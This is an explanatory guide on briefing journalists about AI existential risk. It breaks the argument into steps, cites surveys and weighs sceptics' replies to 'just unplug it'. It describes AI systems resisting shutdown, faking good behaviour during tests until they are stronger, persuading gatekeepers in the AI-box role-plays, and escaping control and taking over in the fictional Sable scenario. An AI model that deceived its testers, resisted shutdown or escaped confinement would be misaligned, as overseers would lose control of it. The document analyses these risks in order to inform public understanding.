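# Explaining AI risk to journalists who are new to the subject

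## What inferential distance is and why this argument is a long one

Some AI researchers think that advanced AI could escape human control, and that this could lead to human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. They call this existential risk from AI. To reach the public, they usually have to explain the claim first to a journalist, who may have anywhere from a few minutes to a few days to learn the subject. The claim is the conclusion of an argument with several steps, and most of the difficulty is in explaining those steps.

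A reporter might ask why people could not just turn the machine off, and a researcher might reply that a system more capable than its operators would see that coming. The researcher thinks this answers the question, but the reporter hears a second claim, stranger than the one it was supposed to support. The reply rests on three unstated assumptions: that the system is pursuing a goal, that a shutdown would get in the way, and that the system could stop people from shutting it down. The reporter can't fill in these steps and has some reason to suspect that they don't exist.

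Inferential distance is the number of steps or concepts a listener still needs before a speaker's conclusion makes sense to them. It depends on the listener as well as the subject. A remark about off switches may be one step away for a reporter who has covered machine learning for years, and five steps away for a presenter who spent the morning covering a by-election.

### Where the idea comes from

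*Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (Yudkowsky, 2007), by one of the earliest writers on AI risk, takes its main example from biology. A biologist tells a physicist that evolution is the simplest explanation of the evidence. The physicist finds this a strong argument, having learned from the history of science, from Newton to Einstein, that simplicity carries great weight. Someone without that background hears a mildly interesting remark, sees the biologist treat it as decisive, and concludes that the biologist is in love with an idea. The biologist sees that the listener is unmoved and concludes that non-scientists are idiots. In the failures Yudkowsky had watched, the explainer usually took one step back towards the listener when two or more were needed.

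His remedy is to start from something the audience already accepts and build each statement on the ones before it. He also warns of two ways speakers lose credibility, both relevant to interviews. One is to put more weight on a point than the audience yet has reason to, even if the point is sound. The other is to let slip that the listener is a dozen steps behind, which the listener will find condescending.

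Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary account of why people misjudge the distance so regularly. Early humans lived in bands of at most 200 people, without writing. Everyone in a band shared the same background, so a person who had found a new oasis had to say where it was, but never what an oasis was or why water was worth having. An explanation needed at most one new concept. Anybody who made a claim with no visible support was probably lying or foolish, and a listener who could not see something obvious was being difficult. On this account, people still carry those expectations into conversations about subjects a hundred steps removed from common knowledge.

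This is a conjecture, and he reports no test of it. Such explanations are easy to produce. In the discussion below the essay, one reader proposed an evolutionary reason why children believe what adults tell them while adults resist new claims, and another reader answered with an equally neat story that predicted the reverse. Whether the conjecture is right makes no practical difference, though, because psychologists have measured people's failure to allow for what others don't know, whatever its origin.

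### The curse of knowledge

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of imagining what it is like not to know something one knows. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, who credit the name to Robin Hogarth, gave it an exact form. Suppose a well-informed person has to guess what a less-informed person would predict. The right guess ignores the extra information altogether. The authors supposed that people land somewhere in between:

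guess = w × (informed prediction) + (1 − w) × (uninformed prediction)

If w is 0, the guesser has set the extra knowledge aside completely, and if w is 1, the guesser assumes everybody else knows it too. If uninformed people would say $3.00 and the true figure is $4.00, a guesser who predicts they would say $3.50 has a w of 0.5.

To measure w, Camerer and colleagues gave 51 students reports on eight real but obscure companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. They then showed other students the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and paid them for guessing what the first group had predicted. These guesses leaned towards the true earnings. Two further groups guessed the same thing without seeing the true figure, and their guesses scattered evenly around the right answer, so knowing the figure had caused the bias. Paying participants did not remove it,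 and neither did feedback. Participants who were told the correct answer after every guess did no better overall than those who were told nothing. Only trading in a market against other informed people reduced the bias, by about half.

One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how the mistake may happen. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned in passing that an acquisition had cost about 30 cents a share in 1979 and would cost less the next year. A reader who already knows the 1980 figure will notice that remark at once, because it explains the rise, and will assume that any sensible reader would have seen its importance. A reader who doesn't know the figure sees one remark among many. Similarly, the considerations that lead to a conclusion about AI stand out to a researcher who has long accepted it, and the researcher forgets that they stand out only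 because the conclusion is already familiar.

The best-known demonstration is a cruder experiment by Newton (1990), who asked people in her doctoral dissertation study to tap out the rhythm of a popular tune and estimate how likely a listener was to name it. In her abstract, she reports substantial overconfidence. According to an account quoted by Defense Industry Daily, which gives the figures usually cited for the study, tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs, but listeners named 3 out of 120, or 2.5%. Tappers therefore overestimated by a factor of 20, the number Wieman (2007) gives in an essay on why well-meant physics teaching so often fails. The listener hears only knocking, without the melody that the tapper hears in their head.

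The factor of 20 does not carry over to interviews, because tapping removes nearly everything that identifies a tune, while a researcher's sentence conveys far more information. When psychologists use less lopsided tasks, the effect is much smaller. In *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) ran seven large experiments in which adults reasoned about someone with a mistaken belief. The participants' own knowledge influenced their answers, but less than half as strongly as in the study that first reported the effect, and the researchers questioned how much it matters in everyday life. *Does social distance modulate adults’ egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* reports an intermediate effect of 0.33 standard deviations in one analysis and 0.46 in another, compared with 0.47 in the original study.

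None of these experiments had anyone explain an argument. The closest to a reporter's work is *Egocentrism over e-mail* (2005), a set of five experiments in which people overestimated how well their emails conveyed emotion and tone, which is still very different from conveying a chain of reasoning. The research supports the claim that people who know something overestimate how much of it others can see, even when they want to get it right. Nobody in this literature has measured how large the error is when a researcher briefs a reporter.

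### The argument in five steps

The case that advanced AI could escape control comes in several versions. A common one runs as follows.

1. AI systems may come to exceed people at planning, and perhaps at nearly all mental tasks. A system much better than the best humans at nearly all of them, persuasion included, would be what researchers call a superintelligence.
2. Engineers train these systems. They do not write them line by line, so they cannot look up in the code what a system will pursue.
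3. Training may instil goals that nobody intended. Researchers call the result misalignment.
4. Most goals give a system reason to keep running and to gain resources, because it can do little towards any goal after a shutdown. The technical name is instrumental convergence.
5. An opponent much more capable than its operators is hard to stop.

Consciousness and malice appear nowhere on the list. Newcomers often supply them, and the argument then sounds like a film plot.

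Experts dispute most of these steps, some heavily. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning. Several of the survey's statements are close to steps in the argument. The last three columns of the table give mean agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Step | Nearest statement in the survey | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
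|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Systems exceed people | Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 2. Trained, not written | None | – | – | – | – |
| 3. Unintended goals | Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (agreement counts against the step) | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| 4. Reasons to keep running | Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
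| 5. Hard to stop | We can always turn off AIs that behave badly (agreement counts against the step) | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The survey statements only loosely match the steps of the argument. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, and a person can doubt that present methods will produce it while expecting some later method to do so. In the statement about self-preservation, the drives emerge "spontaneously", whereas in the argument they follow from whatever goal the system already has. About one in ten of the people Field wrote to replied, perhaps disproportionately those interested in the subject. Only about ten respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme through which he ran the survey. He published the results in February 2025 and warns that opinion in the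 field changes fast enough to make such results out of date within a few years. The doubts about present methods have probably aged the most.

Even so, one pattern in the table is useful. Safety researchers and academics are only about a third of a point apart on whether self-preservation will emerge, but they are 1.64 points apart on the off switch, the widest gap on any of the four statements. A reporter who asks why nobody can pull the plug is asking about the issue on which people who work on AI safety differ most from other people who work on AI. The next section covers the replies to that question.

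There are no figures for the step that AI systems are trained rather than written, because Field did not ask about it. Nobody in machine learning would dispute it, and all of his respondents had at least some familiarity with machine learning algorithms. A researcher is likely to leave the step out for the same reason. A reporter who pictures a program as a list of instructions can then reasonably reply to the worry about unintended goals by suggesting that someone find the bad instruction and delete it. The researcher may spend ten minutes defending the idea that machines can have goals, when the reporter needed to know how AI systems are made.

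### Why long chains fail

If a listener has an 80% chance of grasping each of the five steps, and the chances are independent, the chance of following the whole argument is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 90% per step, it rises to 59%. A researcher who wants an 80% chance of getting the whole argument across needs about 96% at every step.

In practice the steps aren't independent, because a listener who grasps one is more likely to grasp the next. If half of all reporters had a 95% chance of following each step and the other half had a 65% chance, the average would still be 80%, but now 44% of reporters would follow the whole argument. That would include 77% of the better-prepared half and only 12% of the other half. These percentages are invented, but they suggest why a researcher who has had several good interviews with informed reporters can badly misjudge the next one.

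A listener's chance of following the whole argument also can't exceed their chance of following its weakest step. If they have a 30% chance of seeing why a capable system would be hard to stop, then even perfect explanations of the other four steps leave them with a 30% chance of following the whole argument, so time spent polishing the parts that already work is mostly wasted.

A low estimate of the risk isn't evidence that a listener has misunderstood the argument, because the probabilities of its steps also multiply. Someone who follows all five steps and thinks each is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that they all hold at about a third, and may reasonably find a one-in-three chance of disaster alarming. Someone who understands the steps equally well but thinks each is 40% likely should put it at about 1%.

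### Not following and disagreeing

The main objection to the concept of inferential distance is that it gives speakers a flattering explanation for every failure to persuade, since they can assume the listener hasn't caught up yet. Reporters will notice when a researcher who thinks this way answers a real objection with another introductory lesson.

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised versions of this point. One observed that a creationist may understand what a biologist means by simplicity and still think God is the simpler explanation. Another defended listeners who refuse to accept a claim until someone has explained every step, a refusal that is part of a journalist's job. People who take experts at their word about things many steps from what they already know have no protection against frauds, who also claim special knowledge.

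The survey evidence is mixed. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. Of his respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. (His abstract gives that 21% as the share who had "heard of" the term, which understates their familiarity.) People who knew the concepts also worried more. Among those who knew scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest.

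This finding does not deserve much weight. Some 23% of the sample knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, which is about 25 people, so the 15% is about four people. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that the risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation between respondents. The direction of cause is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI are the most likely to read the literature on it. Knowing a term is also a poor measure of understanding the idea. About half the sample agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge, though most did not know the term for the reason, "instrumental convergence".

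Field also ran a direct test. He gave each respondent one short text, either a warning about technology or AI by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *WIRED* article that left out existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the *WIRED* article. If ignorance were the only problem, one would expect a larger change, although a reading of under five minutes may be too short for an argument of this length. Among respondents who did know about instrumental convergence, 29% still expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own. They know the idea but reject a step in the argument. One respondent wrote that intelligence and autonomy are separate matters, and that today's language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This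 objection to the step about goals deserves an argument on that point.

The concept is safe to use only if you can tell a listener who is missing steps of the argument from one who has followed it and disagrees. The simplest way is to ask the listener to restate the argument in their own words, a technique called teach-back. A reporter who says that the machines might wake up and turn on us is missing the steps about training and goals, and more explanation will help. Another reporter might say that training could produce goals nobody chose and that almost any goal is a reason to avoid a shutdown, but doubt that such a system would have the means to resist one. That reporter has followed the argument and disagrees with its last step, so starting over would waste time and be slightly insulting.

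The test has limits. A quick listener can repeat five steps without having weighed any of them, and reporters are practiced at this. Failing the test proves little about the conclusion, since a person who can't reconstruct an argument may still have sound reasons to distrust the people who make it. The test also depends on the researcher judging restatements honestly. Accepting only those that end in agreement repeats the original error. One way to guard against this is for the researcher to restate the reporter's objection and ask whether that is what the reporter meant.

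## Why "we would just outsmart it" is hard to answer

Reporters ask the off-switch question in several forms. Why not unplug it, or keep it locked up? Isn't it only software? What could it do without a body, and wouldn't somebody notice first? Each version names something people could do or rely on, but leaves out what the system might do in response. Researchers consider that response without noticing, while the reporter is picturing a machine that does nothing as someone goes to unplug it.

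Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers by a psychiatrist and blogger, already has most of the standard replies. Some of them are much stronger than others.

### Unplug it

This objection assumes that there is a single machine with a single plug, that someone nearby wants to pull it, and that the machine does nothing to stop them. Alexander disputes the last assumption. He imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can in a year. It would calculate a trillion digits on its own hardware, 200 trillion if it could get hold of a supercomputer 200 times as fast, and none if someone switched it off at the start. Shutdown is the worst outcome for its goal, so it has a reason to prevent it, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive.

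Alexander's numbers make the incentive look enormous, but only because the goal has no upper limit and nothing else counts. Even if a failed attempt to take the faster computer left the system with no digits of pi at all, trying would produce more digits on average whenever the chance of success was above one in 200. Alexander contrasts this goal with a request for the first hundred digits, which a system can finish. He also writes as if engineers program the goal in, which encourages a reporter to look for a bad instruction to fix.

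The reply also explains only why a system would want to resist. Alexander concedes that a safely contained system could do little to resist reprogramming, so his answer to "unplug it" depends on his answer to "keep it confined".

*Un-unpluggability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, relies less on the machine being cunning. If a system gains power fast enough, people with full access to the switch may still be too slow to use it. The essay also raises the questions of who "we" are and how we would agree to unplug anything. Switching off an AI system that a payment network or a hospital depends on would be disruptive, and the people affected may not believe the warning. This is easier to believe than the story about pi, because people already keep harmful things running when stopping them would be too disruptive. But it explains why people would hesitate better than why they would be unable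 to act, and a government facing an openly hostile system might well accept the disruption.

Some researchers have tried to design a system that is indifferent to being switched off. This is difficult because the indifference has to be exact. If the system values staying on even slightly more, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch, and if it values being off more, it has a reason to press the switch itself. If somebody solved this problem and got every developer to use the solution, the reporter's objection would be correct.

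### Keep it confined

Alexander grants that confinement might work. He imagines a superintelligence in an airtight chamber deep in a cave, with no internet connection and only trained security experts to talk to, and calls it "possibly safe but definitely useless". People would build such a system to get something from it, such as a cure for cancer. Once they manufacture the drug it proposes and inject it into millions of patients, the system is affecting the world outside the cave. They could test the drug first, as they test other drugs, so the system would have less opportunity to cause harm this way than he suggests. He also argues that every team would have to be equally careful, since keeping twenty systems in caves doesn't protect anyone from a twenty-first that is left outside.

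This reply has become stronger since 2016 because AI companies now sell systems that browse the web and run programs for their customers, which a reporter can check in a minute. But this shows only that people are unwilling to confine AI, and the reporter may have been asking whether people could confine it if they tried.

A confined AI could still talk to its guards, and Yudkowsky wanted to show that a guard could be a weak point. In 2002 he began a series of role-plays in which he played an AI in a sealed computer and somebody else played its gatekeeper. They typed to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay if the AI was still inside at the end. He staked $10 against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and $20 against David McFadzean that July, and won both games. He later played three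 more for higher stakes and lost two of them. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* (2018) reports the total of three wins in five on his word.

If the reports are true, even one win refutes the claim that nobody who has firmly decided to say no could lose such a conversation. The results support little else. With three wins in five, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, and the same man played the AI every time. A gatekeeper who gave in also lost only a small sum, while a real guard might be risking everyone's life. But the gatekeeper had an easier task than a real guard would, holding out for only a couple of hours against another human.

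The rules also forbade both players to reveal anything except the outcome. Yudkowsky reasoned that anyone who read the winning argument would say it would never have worked on them. But the secrecy means outsiders can't tell whether the gatekeepers gave in to an argument a real AI could use or gave in for some reason specific to the game. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and a researcher who mentions the games to a reporter should say so too, because the reporter will see at once the problem with a demonstration whose transcript is secret.

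Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety research, makes the point more compactly. He asked Popular Science's reporter to imagine "waking up in a prison built by a bunch of blind 5-year-olds". Listeners imagine themselves as the more capable party, and it seems obvious to them that the builders have overlooked something. The image leaves out that a child can lock a steel door without understanding the prisoner. It helps a reporter understand the claim but gives no reason to believe it, because it doesn't show that AI systems will ever be that much more capable than their makers.

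### It is only software, and it has no body

The same article describes a dinner in Cambridge where an older guest told Tallinn that an AI would need a body to take over. Tallinn answered that he could cause plenty of harm from a basement, as long as he was online. The guest had overlooked how much physical work starts with a message. People run factories, move money and hire strangers without being in the room, and software that can write messages and make payments could do the same.

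Alexander's example is Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown person who posted the design for Bitcoin to an internet forum and became a multibillionaire by keeping some of the early coins. This shows that someone can gain great wealth through text alone, but not that a clever enough author could do it at will, since many people have posted ideas to forums and hardly any became rich.

All this is a strong reply to "software can't hurt anyone", but a weak reason to think software would win. A man in a basement can do a lot of damage and still lose to the police. Researchers often argue that software could do damage and then, without noticing the shift, conclude that it could take control. A careful reporter will ask about the difference.

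### We would notice

This objection assumes that a dangerous system looks dangerous before it can do serious harm. Alexander replies that an AI of roughly human ability that wants something its makers would forbid has two options. It can try to get it now, and probably fail and be reprogrammed, or it can behave well until it is stronger. If it understands its position, it will behave well. So at that stage, a system that does honest medical research because it shares its makers' aims looks the same as one that does it only because it can't yet do anything more drastic, or one that is waiting until it is stronger.

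If a deceptive system could fake good behaviour during tests, then good behaviour is no evidence that it is safe, and reporters are right to be wary of a suspicion that nothing could dispel. How far this argument holds depends on how well the system can deceive. If each test has an independent 5% chance of exposing a deceptive system, fifty tests have a 92% chance of exposing it. But fifty clean results are no evidence of safety if the system recognises every test. The sceptic can fairly point out that the first systems to try deception would probably be bad at it, which would give people a chance to notice. The researcher can answer that the tests aren't independent, because a system that recognises one will probably recognise the next.

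Noticing also helps only if there is time to act. Alexander imagines two timelines. In the slow one, AI matches the average person in 2070 and Einstein in 2120, which leaves fifty years to study it. In the faster one, the same step takes one year. A reporter who says we would notice may be assuming the slow timeline without having thought about speed, so it is worth asking.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

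Reporters eventually ask exactly how the machine would win. An honest researcher has to say that they don't know. That answer needn't be an evasion, though it sounds like one, because it is often possible to predict who will win without predicting how.

Chess players have a formula for this. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If the weaker player's rating is lower by *d* points, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

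expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

| Rating deficit *d* | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 0.09 |
| 800 | 0.01 |

A player rated 400 Elo points below their opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(400/400)), or 1/11, which is about nine points from a hundred games. At 800 points below, it is 1/101, or about one point from a hundred games. The formula uses only the rating gap, so we can calculate the expected score without knowing any of the moves. Someone who could predict every move of a stronger opponent could play those moves and would be just as strong, so when the gap is real, nobody can meet a demand to know the winning move in advance.

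*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, makes the same point by distinguishing easy calls from hard ones, according to a review by Adler. It is easy to predict that an ice cube will melt in a cup of water, but hopeless to predict the path of each molecule. Similarly, you will lose to the chess program Stockfish, but no one can predict the sequence of moves. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome of building superintelligence is an easy call and the route to it is a hard one.

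That is a legitimate form of argument, but it needs evidence about the gap. Elo ratings summarise games that have already been played. We know that Stockfish beats strong humans because it has done so repeatedly. Nobody has a rating for a superintelligence against humanity, and the Elo formula can't supply one. You can use the formula to work out what follows from a large gap, but you need some other reason to believe the gap exists.

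The chess comparison is also misleading because chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board. A losing chess player can't cut the power or call in the army, but people facing an AI can. The lack of fixed rules also helps a cleverer opponent, which may find moves nobody knew were available. Both sides would also have to guess at what they can't see, so luck would give the weaker side more chances. The hidden facts might favour either side, because people can't read a trained system's goals and the system can't know everything that people have planned or kept off the network.

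The most important difference between chess and a contest with AI is probably the starting position. Chess players begin with equal forces. In the contest the reporter has in mind, people start with the power stations, the factories, the police and some eight billion bodies, and the system starts with whatever they have connected it to. A strong chess player who begins without a queen can lose to a much weaker one, so it is a mistake to tell a reporter that the machine would win "just as Stockfish would". The researcher can use the comparison to answer a reporter who demands to know the machine's moves, but should then drop it.

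### The trouble with telling a story

A researcher who gives no scenario seems to be appealing to magic, because "it would think of something" could defend a claim about any opponent. Alexander does much the same when he suggests that a superintelligence might discover a pattern of sounds that hypnotises anyone who hears it. He admits that this sounds silly, then says nuclear weapons would have sounded silly to lions. That may be true, but anyone could say the same of any invention.

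When a researcher answers with a scenario, the reporter finds the weakest step, proposes a way to block it, and reasonably thinks that this has dealt with the argument. If the researcher then switches to another route, they seem to be making it up as they go along.

Yudkowsky and Soares ran into this problem in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the middle part of which tells the story of an AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, a company named Galvanic finishes training an advanced reasoning model in the near future, and the model gets out of its makers' control, gathers resources and eventually brings about the end of humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and they warn readers against fixing on one narrative. They admit in *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the same site, that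 anyone could easily pick out implausible details in any story they told. They tried to get round this by giving Sable many options at each stage and presenting its route as one of several to the same end.

Readers objected to the details anyway. Sable thinks in raw numbers, whereas current models largely think in words, and a newly discovered effect lets it think as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of chips. The video makers AI in Context replaced both features in their retelling, as they explain in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their Sable reasons in text and runs as many separate copies. They defend the book's choices as plausible within a few years, but say they wanted to show that a dangerous situation doesn't need a major breakthrough. The change removes an easy objection, because a sudden new ability that makes a safe system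 dangerous at just the right moment looks like a plot device, and a reader who doubts it can put the book down there. The book authors' website also sketches a duller version, in which things go mostly fine until, on an ordinary Tuesday, AI systems acting together have become able to do without people. Readers have less to object to in that version, but a reporter also has less to describe.

A story with ten details, each 80% likely given the ones before, has about an 11% chance of coming true as told. A reporter is therefore right to find any particular story unlikely, even when the person telling it is right about the ending. Suppose instead that there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, and blocking one lowers it only to 61%. This is why researchers are unimpressed when a reporter explains how to block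 one route.

They can also go wrong here, because the second calculation assumes that the routes are independent. If all ten depend on something that people control, such as electricity or a supply of new chips, cutting it off blocks every route. A reporter who says "but it would still need power" may have found such a chokepoint. The researcher then has to explain why people would fail to keep control of the power supply, rather than offer an eleventh route that also needs power.

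### Reasons to think people would win

The case for a chokepoint is stronger than researchers sometimes admit, because AI runs on physical machinery that people own, supply and repair. In Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, says that three companies design the chips, one company in Taiwan makes 90% of them, and one company in the Netherlands makes the machines for making them. Bourgon is arguing that governments could enforce a treaty against superintelligence, but the same facts suggest that a hostile system would depend on many people who could stop working for it, and that it wouldn't survive if it killed them too soon. In the book, Sable can't risk killing everyone early on for this reason.

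The usual answer is that people may give up control voluntarily. If companies let AI systems run factories, power grids and repairs because this is cheaper, people will gradually come to depend on the systems, rather than the other way around. That seems possible, and it doesn't require the systems to outsmart anyone. But it would take years, and most of it would happen in public. Someone who defends the argument this way should acknowledge that they are no longer describing a sudden takeover.

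Sceptics also doubt that more intelligence always brings more power. Spencer Greenberg, the podcast's host, raises a common version of this objection with Bourgon, that the smartest people don't run the world. Bourgon replies that he counts persuasion, strategy and whatever else helps to get things done as intelligence, not just book learning, and that he sees no reason why an AI should be good at mathematics but hopeless with people. This answers the objection as stated, but partly by definition. If intelligence includes every ability that leads to power, then superintelligence must lead to power, and the question becomes whether anyone can build it.

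A better version of the doubt is that the world limits what intelligence can do. Some problems can't be solved by thought alone, because they need slow experiments or because small causes have large and unpredictable effects. Yudkowsky and Soares use that unpredictability to explain why they can't predict the route a superintelligence would take, but it would also make planning harder for the superintelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that chess is unusual, and that few real tasks have human limits so severe that a machine can far outperform trained people. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and think restricting AI systems' power is more promising than worrying about their intelligence. The claim about tasks is a forecast, and each new field in which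 AI clearly outperforms experts counts against it, though the distinction between intelligence and power would still hold.

*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four main ways humanity might survive AI. Technical barriers may keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us (a technical plateau), or humanity may ban the research (a cultural plateau). If very powerful systems do arrive, their goals may give them no reason to destroy us (alignment), or people may reliably detect and disable the ones that would (oversight). "We would just outsmart it" is a short version of the oversight story.

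One paper argues that we can't count on outsmarting a dangerous AI, because every safeguard relies on something fallible. A shutdown switch may fail, and so may a human supervisor. Small risks add up over a long enough period, but the result depends heavily on the period, which in the paper is a few thousand years. A 0.1% risk each year comes to 63% over a thousand years, but to only 1% over ten. For a reporter asking about the next decade, this argument has little force unless the yearly risk is much higher, and that needs separate support.

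The natural way to keep the yearly risk down is to use AI systems to guard against others. Cappelen and colleagues take this seriously, because the tools for checking AI systems improve as the systems become more capable, and protection might improve faster than danger. They answer that the two won't advance in step, so there will be periods when the safeguards can't handle some new ability. They say the same of a world in which several hostile AIs hold one another in check. Both replies show that the protection could fail at some point, but not that it would fail badly enough to end humanity. The greater worry is that people may not be able to trust AI defenders. If they all had similar training, they may share the same faults and have more in common with the attacker than with their owners.

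Sceptics can also argue that smaller failures would warn us before a disaster. The argument for disaster is strongest if the first serious failure is also the last, and most technologies don't fail like that. Cappelen and colleagues agree that an accident could persuade governments to ban dangerous research and give them a point to agree on. They add that it would have to be large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to fix with a small adjustment. Larger accidents are more persuasive but less likely to come in time. Past accidents have had mixed effects. The Hindenburg fire ended the airship business, but cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal. AI systems got out of their makers' control in 2026, in incidents that a later section describes, so warnings have already come, and the open question is how people will respond to them.

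The four survival stories also show how much the risk estimate depends on the outsmarting question. The chance of disaster is the chance that all four fail, each judged on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance gets 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. At 90% each, the risk is one in 10,000, and at 10% each it is about 66%. Suppose a researcher completely convinces the person at 50% that people could never outsmart or switch off a hostile superintelligence. The chance that oversight works drops to zero, and the estimated risk doubles to 12.5%. That person still gives survival a seven-eighths chance, because they also think the technology may stall, governments may ban it, or its goals may turn out harmless.

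None of these inputs comes from data, and the outcome depends on how one divides up the question. Someone who answers "fifty-fifty" to everything gets a 6% chance of disaster when the question is divided into four ways to survive, and 3% when it is divided into five steps towards disaster. Cappelen and colleagues like the four-way version partly because it makes the sceptic explain how humanity survives, whereas sceptics usually just pick holes in a story of disaster. This is a useful exercise for a reporter, but they don't have to accept that the sceptic bears the burden of proof, which journalists normally leave with whoever is making the alarming claim.

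### What the argument needs

The claim that people couldn't outsmart an AI depends on a large gap in capability. If the gap were small, people would probably win because of the advantages they start with, such as power stations and a population of eight billion, and a hostile AI would be a familiar security problem, like a skilled criminal gang. The gap need not come from a single mind. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of systems at about human level, in charge of much of the economy and its weapons, might be enough. In either case, a researcher should be able to explain what would outweigh people's advantages.

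An AI that can outsmart us is a threat only if its goals also conflict with ours. The chess program Stockfish can beat any human player but threatens nobody, because it has no goals outside the game. Cappelen and colleagues note that humanity could survive powerful AI that didn't love us or share our morals, as long as it had no reason to destroy us. They doubt that this will be easy to achieve, because most goals use up resources that people also want, and people will keep trying to control systems that would do better without control. They add that a developer whose AI was indifferent to humans and left them alone would then build a more useful one.

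The chess comparison makes it easy to miss the second requirement, that the AI system be an opponent, because chess players have already agreed to be opponents. A reporter who doubts that AI systems would be opponents, or that they will ever be so much more capable than the people around them, has a complete reply to the argument without having to explain how anyone would reach the switch.

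## How specialist and general reporters differ

A reporter's job gives some clue to which steps of the argument they are missing. A specialist regularly covers science, technology or AI and has built up knowledge and sources in that field. A generalist covers many subjects and comes to AI for one story or programme, so the explanation one needs may bore the other.

### What a specialist brings

Much of a specialist's advantage comes from habits. A good science reporter reads the paper as well as the press release, calls people who had no part in the work, and is comfortable with results that have error bars. A reporter who has spent years on AI also remembers earlier announcements, so a company can't easily present an old breakthrough to them as new.

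The Open Notebook, a website about the craft of science journalism, tries to teach these habits. Its guide *Covering Modern Data Analysis* (2021) asked science journalists to act as filters, because research that uses AI can be alarmingly sloppy and a "glitz factor" hides the flaws. A newer guide, *AI is Changing Science* (Cutts, October 2026), tells reporters to learn the principles, strengths and weaknesses of the various technologies called AI, and to work out when a scientist's use of AI is worth a story. Cutts adds that reporters who know their beat well will find it easier to see through hype.

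A science reporter's experience is good preparation for covering AI as a research tool, but the argument about losing control concerns a narrower class of systems. A reporter who has just written about software that predicts the shapes of proteins may wonder how it could resist a shutdown. It couldn't, and a researcher can save them both time by saying so at once and then explaining which systems the argument is about.

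*Finding Out about Science through the News* (Varda and Iordanou, 2025) is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of reporter, but it covers only two focus groups, one of four specialist science journalists and one of five journalists who covered science among other things. The specialists mainly wanted to explain science, including how it works. One said that readers want absolutes, and that learning more about a subject doesn't mean everything before was wrong. The specialists also asked outside experts for criticism of new research.

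The non-specialists wanted to be objective, by which they meant accurately reporting what the scientist had said and letting the public judge. They understood fairness as balance. One would consult both doctors and alternative medicine practitioners as experts on health, partly because the latter were so visible on social media. Only the non-specialists mentioned clicks and speed, and one of them said "We just reproduce the news" and doubted that their work was science journalism at all.

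The study covered only nine journalists, too few to learn much about the profession. The researchers recruited the specialists through a European association, and most of them wrote for science outlets, while the others came from local newsrooms, so the groups differed in employer as well as expertise. The researchers also recorded what the journalists said about their work but did not check it against their articles. They believe their study is the first of its kind, so there is little to compare it with.

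If the pattern is real, it matters for interviews, because a reporter who aims to repeat a source accurately will also repeat a careless sentence. A specialist is more likely to read the sentence to someone else and ask what they think.

Generalists' habit of quoting both sides also works differently for AI risk than for vaccines. Putting a doctor next to a vaccine sceptic misleads the audience because nearly all the evidence is on one side. Field's survey, described earlier, found no such agreement about AI, even among people who work on it, so a generalist who quotes one worried expert and one unworried expert gives a roughly accurate picture. But the audience doesn't learn where the experts disagree. Two experts may both accept that AI systems could acquire unwanted goals and differ only on whether people could switch them off, yet the article will present them as disagreeing about whether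 AI is dangerous.

### What a generalist works under

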